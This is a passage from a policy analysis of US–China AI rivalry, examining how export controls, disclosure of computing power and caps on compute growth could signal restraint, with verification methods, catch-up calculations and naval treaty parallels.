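Supporters of the controls can reply that a comfortable lead lets a country slow down to make its AI safer without falling behind. If the United States paused for six months, it would end up three months behind if it had started three months ahead, but would still lead if it had started twelve months ahead. On this view, the controls would make an American pause politically possible.

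China would have good reason to suspect that pause was a trick, since the United States would be asking for credit for stopping while still holding China back. Suppose the controls halve the speed of Chinese progress. During a six-month American pause, China would gain only three months, so a one-year American lead would shrink to nine months. A United States that was still racing could easily accept that, particularly if it wanted time to fix a technical problem.

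The Cairo Review essay quotes a proponent who hopes to isolate adversaries until they are "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". A Chinese official would probably take this to mean that Washington intends to set the terms from a position of strength. The two governments agreed to hold an AI dialogue while the controls were in force, so the essay goes too far in arguing that the controls prevent cooperation on AI safety. Still, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, in The Straits Times, suggests that the November rule may have made the dialogue harder.

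The supporters are right that a lead makes slowing down safer for the United States. But any months of lead that the United States gives up to prove its restraint can no longer protect it. To make a pause convincing, Washington would have to let China catch up by more than a state racing for superiority would willingly accept, either by relaxing some controls during the pause or by pausing for longer.

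### How China read the relaxations of 2025 and 2026

Lifting controls should be stronger evidence of a state's intentions than imposing them, because few racing states would lift them. On the first set of numbers above, 5 per cent of racing governments and 20 per cent of restrained ones would go without controls. A rival that saw Washington abandon them should therefore cut its estimate of the chance that Washington is racing from 40 to about 14 per cent. But if another 10 per cent of racing governments would lift controls to make money, the estimate should fall only to about 33 per cent.

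The actual relaxations were much smaller, and the Trump administration did not present them as reassurance. When it dropped the Biden rule in May 2025, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler promised to share technology with trusted countries while "keeping the technology out of the hands of our adversaries", according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). The Bureau also warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law. It softened the wording after China protested, but its commerce ministry said the warning was still discriminatory in substance, as IstoÉ's *China diz que posição dos EUA sobre Huawei vai contra conversas* reports.

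The motive for resuming H20 sales was even more openly commercial. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television in July 2025 that the United States was not selling China its best, second-best or third-best chips. He wanted to sell enough for Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Within weeks, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20, which the company denied, and began discouraging Chinese firms from buying it. Beijing seems to have seen the sales as an attempt to keep China dependent.

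The H200 decision looked similar, since it came with a payment to the American government and a rule worded in terms of superiority. It also did not last, as Nvidia's shipments stopped within about ten months of the January rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said after the Shenzhen summit that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff. When reporters asked about Trump's wish to sell only less advanced chips, Guo Jiakun referred them to his earlier criticism.

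This evidence is thin, because officials in Beijing may have been more relieved than they admitted. But they more likely saw these steps as commerce. Even a sincere easing would have been hard to recognise among so many reversals. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often takes or threatens action on technology before meetings with Xi. China could therefore also have read both the tightening and the easing as bargaining.

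### Adjustments that could change the reading

A restrained government can adjust its export controls without dropping them all. The table compares four adjustments, and its ratings are rough judgements.

| Adjustment | Cost to American security | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A published purpose and end-point | Low | High if the Bureau can amend it alone, medium if Congress puts it in law |
| A fixed performance gap | Medium, since China gets steadily better chips | High for future sales, low for chips already delivered |
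| Licences for civilian users, with monitoring | Medium, since armed forces may use civilian models | High for rented compute, low for chips already delivered |
| Relief in exchange for verified limits | Low to medium, depending on the inspections | Medium if relief comes in stages |

**A published purpose and end-point.** The Bureau could name the uses it wants to prevent and the conditions under which it would lift each control. It could also give rules an expiry date, so that renewing them required a new decision and a public reason. This would answer the charge that containment is permanent. But a state racing for superiority could publish the same text and renew the rules every time. The Bureau can also change its rules overnight, because American law exempts them from the usual public notice, and it has recently reinterpreted old rules. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a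 New Toaster* (2026), the Bureau now claims that its 2023 rule already banned renting compute to Chinese companies, which many of those companies had thought was legal. An end-point would be more believable in a statute, though Congress currently wants to tighten the controls.

The Bureau could keep a fixed performance gap between the best American chip and the best one China may buy, much like the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned. The January 2026 rule instead set a fixed ceiling on chip performance. Suppose the best American chip is twice as powerful as the best one China may buy, and American chips double in power every two years. If the ceiling never moves, the gap grows from two times to eight times in four years. It stays at two times if the ceiling rises automatically with American chips. A state seeking the largest possible lead would dislike a rising ceiling much more than one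 seeking a modest military margin. Because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, the Bureau would also need to limit quantity, as the H200 rule does.

The United States could license chip sales to hospitals, factories and universities that accepted checks on where the chips were and who used them. The H200 rule already required exporters to list remote users in countries such as China, and some senators want the Commerce Department to track chips after sale. But tracking would feed the suspicion that Chinese regulators voiced about the H20. It could also miss the main problem, because a chip's location does not reveal whether a model trained on it has a military use.

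Renting compute to Chinese customers is safer for the United States than selling them chips, because the operator of a data centre outside China can cut them off quickly. That makes renting less reassuring, though, since the customers know they could lose access in a crisis. Chips delivered to China are hard to take back, so selling them is a more credible concession, but also a more dangerous one if China is racing.

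**Relief in exchange for verified limits.** Washington could release chips in batches, sending each new batch only after inspectors confirmed that China was using the previous one within agreed limits. This would be a greater sacrifice for a United States seeking superiority than for a restrained one, because the chips would help China narrow the gap. Inspections would also give the United States information about Chinese data centres that it lacks today. For the offer to signal restraint, the United States would have to accept comparable limits itself. Otherwise Beijing would see the controls as a way to extract concessions while American companies carried on as before. A small first batch would limit the damage if China cheated, but it would also be weaker evidence of restraint, because a United States seeking superiority could release it without giving up much of its lead.

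## Disclosing the build-out of computing power

A government could publish how much computing power it and its companies have, where that computing power is located, and how much they plan to add. This is one of the easier signals to send, because nobody has to stop building. How much the disclosure reassures a rival depends on how much it adds to what the rival could already find out, and on whether the rival can check that nothing is missing.

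### What to declare

A useful declaration would list:

- every site above an agreed size, including data centres abroad that the state's companies own or rent
- the number of AI chips at each site, by model, and any chips in storage
- power capacity, including generators on the site
- who owns each site and who uses it
- the construction schedule for the next two or three years
- the share of compute reserved for government, and the share used to train new models

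A count of chips can mislead because some chips are much faster than others. Analysts therefore often convert chips into H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's arithmetic speed with that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20 chips, equal to about 224,000 H100s. At that rate, a state could truthfully declare a million chips and have the training power of only about 150,000 H100s. But arithmetic speed is an incomplete measure, since the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running a finished model.

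National totals are no clearer. Trivium China (2026) puts Inner Mongolia's AI compute at 277 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second), or about 17 per cent of the national total, which implies a total of about 1,600 exaflops. Yet *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) gives China's national target for 2025 as only 300 exaflops. The two figures are probably based on operations on numbers of different lengths. If a state lists its chips by model in its declaration, its rival can convert their capacity to a common measure itself.

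Stored chips matter because a state can install them later. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* explains that Huawei kept up its output of AI chips in 2024 and 2025 by using a stockpile of dies (the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits) made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. A declaration that covered only working data centres would have missed this stockpile.

### What a rival can already find out

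The research organisation Epoch AI runs the most detailed public tracker of AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts find sites through news, company announcements and satellite images. A large AI data centre usually has cooling units with fans outside, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories lack. The analysts count and measure the fans, then estimate the power available to the computers inside, known as IT power:

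IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

At one Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A local permit listed almost exactly the same figure. To estimate the number of chips from the power capacity, analysts usually have to infer the chip type from what the owner was buying at the time.

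Epoch AI reckons that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. If it puts a site at 500 MW, the real figure is therefore probably between about 360 and 700 MW. These are the five largest sites Epoch AI tracked in November 2026, with a large Chinese one for comparison:

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
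| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 |

Even the ranking of the largest data centers is unsettled. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, ranked Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch lists New Carlisle as the first site to reach a gigawatt (1,000 MW), while the rival tracker SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth.

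Outsiders know less about China, where fewer permits are available online. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* draws on other evidence. Analysts inferred that buildings were in operation from the coloured smears that moving fans leave in satellite images, and in one case from cars parked in front. They learned from a local government notice that another building was almost ready. But what is inside the buildings remains partly a guess. On 6 November, Epoch AI cut its estimate for another Huawei site, at Wuhu, from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, according to its *AI data centers updates*. It had changed its view of which chips were there, so its estimate of the site's power changed by only 1 per cent.

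A rival can also count chips as they leave the factory and subtract those that went elsewhere. Such counts rest on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Mistakes can be large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that a failure to subtract Oracle's chips from another category inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent.

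For China, the main difficulty is smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records independently hint at the same traffic. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

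Governments already require some reporting, mostly for other purposes:

- **United States.** President Biden's 2023 order made companies report large computing clusters to the government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Local building and air-quality permits remain, and many are public.
- **European Union.** Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power must report their energy use every year, though sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. Developers of general-purpose models must also document how much computation they used in training.
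- **China.** Large building projects need an energy review, and many public AI services must register with the internet regulator. Officials publish regional and national compute totals.

None of the three publishes a register of AI chips by site. The European exemption also applies to the sites that would worry a rival most.

An American declaration would therefore add little about where the biggest data centres are, but it would show who uses them, since AI companies' deals to rent compute are often secret, and how much compute the government has reserved. A Chinese declaration would add more basic facts. For example, The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a planned site of about a gigawatt that DeepSeek has not confirmed and that is known only from press reports citing unnamed people.

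### Showing that nothing is missing

Inspectors can check declared sites by sampling. If a state declares 100 data centres and five of the entries are false, inspectors who visit 45 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. But even if they visited all 100, they would not know whether the state had other data centres it had not declared.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that a verifier has to confirm that declared work is what the state says it is, that known data centres are doing no undeclared work, and that nobody is hiding data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Their framework covers computing on the scale of thousands of AI chips running for months, so it would not cover a university's small cluster.

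Chips can go unaccounted for even when the seller checks on them, as happened with the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The remaining 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but nobody has proved it.

### A worked example

Suppose a state declares one million chips, each as powerful as an H100. Its rival estimates from supply chains that the state has 1.1 million, plus or minus 15 per cent, so the true number should lie between 935,000 and 1,265,000. The declaration falls inside that range, so either government could call it consistent with the evidence.

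The rival can still use the estimate to rule out a secret programme half the size of the declared one. If the state were hiding half a million chips, its total would be 1.5 million, far above the estimated range.

The estimate cannot rule out 265,000 hidden chips, which is more than three times the estimated compute at Huawei's Horinger site and about a quarter of what OpenAI has at Abilene. It also gives no evidence for honesty over moderate cheating. If the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, it fits an honest state with 1.0 million chips and a cheating state with 1.2 million equally well, because each figure is 100,000 from the midpoint of 1.1 million.

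Power needs narrow the possibilities a little. At Abilene's ratio of power to compute, the 265,000 chips would need about 215 MW. A single site of that size would be hard to hide from satellites, but three sites of about 70 MW might escape notice, since Epoch AI warns that it can easily miss data centres below 100 MW. If the chips were Huawei's and used as much power as those at Horinger, the state would need about 560 MW and at least six sites below 100 MW, so China would find secrecy harder to maintain with domestic chips.

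A more precise estimate could make an honest state's declaration look like a lie. If the rival narrowed its error to 5 per cent, its range would start at 1,045,000, above the declared figure. But Epoch AI assumes that chips take about three months to go from sale to use, so a state buying 100,000 a quarter would have that many in transit, enough to explain the whole gap. The two sides would need to agree in advance how to count chips that are in transit, in storage or broken.

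The 15 per cent is also generous for China, where the range for smuggled chips alone is 1.3 million wide, on a total of roughly two million. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a second ChinaTalk study, estimates the total from demand, but this does not solve the uncertainty problem. Its result depends on what share of China's chips is working at any moment, and changing that share by one percentage point moves the total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents.

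### Ways to check, now and later

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. They argue that each could eventually verify compliance alone, and that if several were used together, each would compensate for failures in the others.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of what they have done | Basic versions are common, but verification needs much more research | The rival may distrust the chip's maker, and old chips may need replacing |
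| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs development | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors estimate total computing, and secure chips repeat part of the declared work | Needs development | States must build separate trusted clusters for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Ready now | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
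| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Ready now | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted signals and cyber operations | In use now | Hard to show to third parties, and provocative |

Satellite images, public records and ordinary site visits can supplement these layers without new technology.

The technical layers are the most precise, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round them until research makes substantial progress. The Oxford Martin scheme depends on similar equipment. A tap or a power meter can monitor only the site where it is installed, so for hidden sites the rival has to rely mainly on people, intelligence and supply records.

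Witnesses can provide very good evidence, but they may come forward late. Pasechnik defected in 1989, well over a decade after the Soviet Union had begun secretly expanding its biological weapons programme. A secret AI cluster needs electricians, chip suppliers and engineers as well as researchers, so a rival has more chances of finding a witness. But a government that punishes leaks severely could keep these people quiet for a year or two, which may be long enough for it to gain a decisive advantage.

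Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 projects above 100 MW announced since 2021, the largest of which are planned with their own off-grid power supply. This could make checking harder, because a rival that watched electricity networks for sudden jumps in demand would miss these sites, though their gas turbines would still be visible from above.

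### When openness alarms

A published list of data centres can help an attacker choose targets. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival might attack data centres and chip factories, believing it could keep the war limited. The largest sites are already public, so publishing their addresses adds little risk. Disclosing which ones train frontier models adds much more risk, because an attacker could then concentrate on a few buildings.

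Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction see some merit in that exposure. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains that they would put data centres in remote areas so that a rival could strike them without killing civilians. A rival that knows it could stop a dangerous project may be less tempted to strike early. But few governments would want to trust a rival to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. As a compromise, a state could declare regional totals first and give exact locations only to inspectors about to visit.

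Companies also have reason to object, because competitors could use chip counts and contracts to work out what each developer can train next. Governments could exchange the details in confidence. This would protect companies from each other, but not if a rival state passed the figures to its own firms.

Smuggled chips would complicate China's declaration. If China declared them, American officials could use the list to find the smugglers, but if it left them out, its total would fall well short of American estimates and look dishonest. The United States could promise not to use the declaration for enforcement, but Congress would probably attack the promise and China might not believe it. As a better inducement, Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States might be able to replace broad bans with narrower rules if it could verify how China used exported chips.

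Disclosure could also alarm a rival by confirming the size of the sender's lead. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Beijing can already read that estimate, but an official American figure would remove any reassuring doubt about it. The earlier example of preventive action multiplied 50, 40 and 40 per cent to reach an 8 per cent chance of subjection. Suppose an honest declaration lowers the third figure, the chance that the sender would abuse a decisive advantage, from 40 to 35 per cent, but reveals so many chips that the second, the chance that the sender is on track for such an advantage, rises from 40 to 60 per cent. The chance of subjection is then 10.5 per cent, above the 10 per cent at which the rival in that example would act.

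A state can also alarm its rivals by saying nothing about its build-out. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which American analysts notice a Chinese stockpile of advanced chips and mistake it for a sprint to superintelligence, when China is preparing a national cloud service. China might prevent that mistake by declaring the planned use and the customers before the chips arrive. Such a declaration is most useful when a state's real plans are less threatening than they look from outside.

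Even a perfect count of a state's chips would miss much of what determines who wins an AI race. AI Frontiers points to algorithms, model architectures and more efficient use of data as other factors, and cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which needed much less infrastructure than American frontier models. A rival therefore should not treat a low compute total as proof that a state's ambitions are limited.

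### How disclosure scores

Observability is medium overall. A rival can confirm large buildings by satellite and, with inspections, could confirm the chips inside. But it would mostly have to take the disclosing state's word that the disclosure is complete.

A state that is ahead and racing openly loses little by disclosure, because it can publish everything and carry on. A state planning a secret sprint has more to lose, but only if its rival has a fair chance of finding what it leaves out. The shares of computing power reserved for government and for training would reveal the most about intent, but they are also the easiest to misstate, because the same chips can train a model one month and serve customers the next.

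Disclosure is highly reversible, because a government can stop publishing at any time. But the figures it has already published would remain useful for a while. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a rival could still use last quarter's figures to estimate what the government could have running in the next few months.

A single declaration is therefore weak evidence of restraint. Regular declarations are stronger evidence, because each new total has to match the last one plus deliveries minus retirements. A state with hidden chips would have to keep its false accounts consistent with factory records, customs data and power use for years. Regular declarations would also give both sides an agreed starting figure if they later decided to cap growth.

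## Capping the growth of national computing power

A cap on compute limits how much AI computing power a country may have, or how fast the total may grow. A racing state gives up more under a cap than under disclosure, because it has to forgo chips or data centres it would otherwise buy or build. How much more it gives up depends on which computing power counts towards the cap, who has to comply and how fast the rival's compute is growing.

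### What to count

The simplest way to set a cap is to count chips. *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (Bloomberg, March 2026) reported that American officials were considering a limit on each Chinese company's purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, with similar chips from AMD counting towards it. A cap on numbers could work for one generation of chips, but over the long term it would push builders towards faster ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, rose by about 65 per cent in one quarter of 2026, while their total computing power doubled.

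Counting operations per second solves that problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses H100-equivalents, each worth 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. It also counts memory, which matters because running AI agents depends on memory and on the links between chips as well as on arithmetic. Epoch AI found that, for this reason, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

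Megawatts are the easiest unit for a rival to check from above, but a cap in megawatts would still let computing power grow because chips keep getting more efficient. According to Epoch AI, the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Those rates equal 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold growth a year, so by replacing its chips, a site could expand its computing capacity about 1.4-fold a year without using more power. An equal cap in megawatts would also favour the United States because, by the estimates in the previous section, a megawatt at Stargate Abilene supports about 2.6 times as much computing as a megawatt at Huawei's Horinger site.

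The limit is probably best set in operations per second, with a second limit on memory and a cross-check against electrical power.

A cap can limit a country's total computing power or the rate at which it grows. A limit on the growth rate leaves room for ordinary business, but the amount of computing power it allows depends on the starting figure. A government that expects such a limit has a reason to rush in chips before the count, or to declare chips it does not have and acquire them later. China would have a reason to declare too few, because some of its chips were smuggled, but leaving those out could shrink its allowance by about a third.

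### Whose compute, and who enforces the limit

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicts that American cloud companies will build wherever electricity is cheap and obstacles are few. A cap that covered only chips on American soil would therefore lead them to build abroad. A cap based only on ownership would miss the foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent chips. The safest rule would count each chip toward the caps of the country where it is located, the country of its owner and the country of its main user. This would count some chips two or three times, but it would also make sure that every chip is counted.

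Small countries might still offer to host developers seeking to avoid a cap. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that chip-producing states would be unlikely to supply a "compute haven" that undercut their own security and competitiveness. That is plausible for a haven both superpowers dislike, but less so for a friendly country where American companies build data centers with the US government's approval.

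Exemptions can be generous for small users. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 in 2025) unmonitored. They would also allow special permission for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. An exemption for the armed forces would make the cap useless as a signal, because the rival fears military use most. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier treaty draft, covers both civilian and military AI.

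Even a cap with no exemptions would let a government move existing computing power into a single frontier AI project. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, and it puts OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million, and if 72 per cent of that is in the United States, the American stock is about 12 million. A government that took over all of it could give one project about seven times OpenAI's compute. A national cap therefore also needs a limit on how much compute any one project may use.

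In the United States, the government would have to enforce a cap on only a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. Under the MIRI draft, companies would keep their data centres and accept monitoring. Scher and colleagues note that Congress has bound private industry to treaties before, with a 1998 law on chemical weapons and amendments to the Clean Air Act on ozone-depleting substances. The government could also buy out owners through eminent domain, its power to take private property for fair compensation. For a growth cap, Congress would also have to divide the national allowance among competing companies, perhaps by auction. An executive order could do some of this faster, but the next president could revoke it. China's government could limit growth by refusing energy approvals for new sites.

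### What the published proposals would limit

Miotti and the MIRI team both propose limits on the computation used to train individual AI systems, not on a country's total computing power. They express the limits as total operations over a training run, not operations per second. The MIRI draft also requires every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to move into declared and monitored facilities within 120 days. A cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the banned level of training, so the hardware rule helps enforce the training limit.

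The nearest thing to a national cap is a limit that one country would impose on another. In August 2025, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) wrote to the Commerce Department about using export rules to hold China's total compute to 10 per cent of the American level. The committee said this would keep China dependent on American hardware for longer while limiting its frontier AI.

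| Proposal | What it limits | Threshold | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Computation used to develop one system | Ban above 10^24 operations, regulation above 10^21 | All members |
| Scher and colleagues | Computation in one training run | Ban above 10^24 operations (10^23 for further training of existing models), approval needed above 10^22 | All members |
| House Select Committee on the CCP | A country's total compute | 10 per cent of the American total | China |
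| Plan reported by Bloomberg | One company's purchases | 75,000 H200-class chips | Chinese companies |

None of these proposals would show that the United States is holding back its total compute. The two treaty drafts are meant to prevent superintelligence, and the two export plans are meant to keep China behind.

### How long a lead would survive

A cap that the leader alone accepts can be a strong signal, because it may surrender the lead. If the leader has R times the rival's compute, and the two stocks grow by factors of a and b each year, with b larger than a, the rival catches up after

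t = ln R / ln (b / a) years

Estimates of R vary widely. Epoch AI's estimates of the American and Chinese shares of compute added since 2022 imply an American lead of about 7 to 1. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts it at roughly 10 to 1. A May 2025 count of large clusters implies 5 to 1. The highest figure is based on who owns the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, so the five American companies alone had about 14 times as much.

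The growth rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Stanford HAI estimates that the total stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. China's share has been falling, so its stock is probably growing more slowly than the world's. The table shows how many years China would need to catch up if the United States capped its growth at 1.5-fold a year.

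| American lead today | China grows 2-fold a year | 2.5-fold | 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 7 to 1 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 10 to 1 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 14 to 1 | 9.2 | 5.2 | 3.3 |

In the middle of this range, the United States would lose its lead in about four years. A government planning to win the race over a decade would be unlikely to accept this, but one that expected to win within a year might, because after a year the United States would still have more than four times China's compute and 60 per cent of what it would have had without the cap. Agreeing to the cap is therefore the strongest signal if a decisive advantage takes years to build, and a weaker one as AI progress speeds up.

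China may also be unable to grow at these rates. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. If export controls held Chinese growth below 1.5-fold a year, China would never catch up and the United States would give up nothing by accepting the cap. To make the cap convincing, the United States would probably have to ease the controls somewhat.

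A rival might also demand a one-sided cap. In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war if development continues. The two governments then agree that China can check that American AI development is moving slowly. China might also get access to older American models or a share of the economic gains. If the United States accepted a cap under such a threat, that would be weak evidence of its intentions, though the cap would still limit what it could do.

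### Better algorithms under a fixed limit

A cap on hardware does not stop software from improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Ho and colleagues give a 95 per cent range of about 1.8 to 5.3 for that factor. Multiplying hardware growth by this gain in efficiency gives the growth of "effective compute".

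| Hardware growth per year | Efficiency gain of 1.8-fold | 3-fold | 5.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (no cap) | 4.5 | 7.5 | 13.3 |
| 1.5-fold (cap) | 2.7 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| None (freeze) | 1.8 | 3.0 | 5.3 |

Under the middle estimate, a country without a cap increases its effective compute tenfold in about 14 months. Capping hardware growth at 1.5-fold a year extends this to 18 months, and freezing hardware extends it to 25 months. To hold effective compute steady, a country would have to retire two-thirds of its hardware every year.

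These figures may overstate the problem, because a cap would leave researchers with less compute to test new ideas. But progress can also jump, and Scher and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was alone worth about two years of ordinary gains. They propose restricting research on better algorithms as well. Otherwise, they warn, the size of cluster that needs monitoring would shrink by two-thirds each year. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years, and it would eventually cover ordinary home computers.

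If both countries learn the same techniques for using computing power more efficiently, those gains do not change how long China needs to catch up. If the United States keeps its techniques secret, catching up could take much longer. Suppose that efficiency improves 3-fold a year in the United States but only 2-fold in China. If a cap holds American hardware growth to 1.5-fold a year while Chinese hardware grows 2.5-fold, effective compute (hardware multiplied by efficiency) grows 4.5-fold a year in the United States and 5-fold in China. Starting from a 7-to-1 American lead, China would need more than 18 years to catch up, instead of about four if efficiency improved equally in both countries. A rival should therefore check whether the capped state is hiding its research as well as whether it is obeying the cap.

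### Naval limits before and after the First World War

Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the British navy, proposed a "naval holiday" in March 1912. He expected Germany to start building three capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in 1913, and Britain to start five in response. He told Parliament that if Germany built none of its three that year, Britain would build none of its five. In October 1913 he offered to delay four British ships for twelve months if Germany delayed two.

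Germany refused both times. Kaiser Wilhelm II replied that such arrangements were possible only between allies. A German law fixed the building programme, and naval officials feared that idle shipyards would lay off their workers. Above all, Britain already had the larger fleet, and a holiday would preserve its lead. Churchill had also excluded from his offer the ships that Canada was expected to pay for, much as a government today might exclude data centres abroad. Historians disagree about how sincere he was, but that hardly matters to the test of cost, since a Britain determined to rule the seas forever would also have been glad to save the money and keep its lead.

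The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did better. It ended very expensive building programmes in the three leading navies, those of the United States, Britain and Japan. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, half of them still under construction. The treaty set the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese capital ships in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy, and mostly stopped new construction for ten years. The United States could have afforded to outbuild everyone, so it gave up a lead it could have had when it accepted equality with Britain. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty listed the ships for scrapping by name, and that members exchanged inventories and told each other when they replaced a ship.

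Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American total. It accepted 60 partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific, which made their larger fleets less dangerous to Japan.

Competition soon moved to ships outside the cap. The treaty limited the size and guns of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers, so the navies raced to build cruisers of the maximum permitted size. Another treaty in 1930 closed much of this gap. But many Japanese officers had resented the inferior ratio from the start, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal. The limits ended in 1936, and the next year Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

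The naval cases suggest that a leader's offer is more convincing when it gives up superiority, and that states will put their effort into whatever the cap does not cover. They are weaker evidence about how long a compute cap would last, because battleships took about three years to build and were easy to count.

### A cap that freezes the leader's advantage

If the United States and China both limited growth to 1.5-fold a year, the American lead would stay at 7 to 1 indefinitely, and the absolute gap between them would more than triple in three years. China could reasonably see this as another naval holiday, and the House committee's figure of 10 per cent would strengthen its suspicion.

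A lasting gap is also dangerous for the leader. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state racing to superintelligence risks war if its rivals understand the stakes, can detect the project and do not believe they can win the race. If China were stuck at one-seventh of America's total computing power, it could not believe for long that it would win. Letting the gap narrow gives a rival less reason to attack, but exposes the leader if the rival is the one racing.

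Unequal growth rates could balance these risks. Each version below starts with an American lead of 7 to 1.

| American limit | Chinese growth | American lead after three years | Cost to a racing United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | Also limited to 1.5-fold | 7 to 1 | Low |
| 1.5-fold a year | Limited to 2-fold | 3 to 1 | Medium |
| 1.5-fold a year | 2.5-fold, no limit | 1.6 to 1 | High, unless it expects to win within a year or so |
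| No growth | 2.5-fold, no limit | China leads by about 2 to 1 | High |

The second version is the most practical. The two governments could let China's computing power grow faster until the United States had only an agreed multiple of it, perhaps twice as much, and then both countries would grow at the same rate. The United States would keep some protection in case China raced, and China would know that the gap was closing. They would still have to agree on the final ratio, and the Japanese case shows how much resentment a permanent second place can cause.

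### How quickly a state could break out

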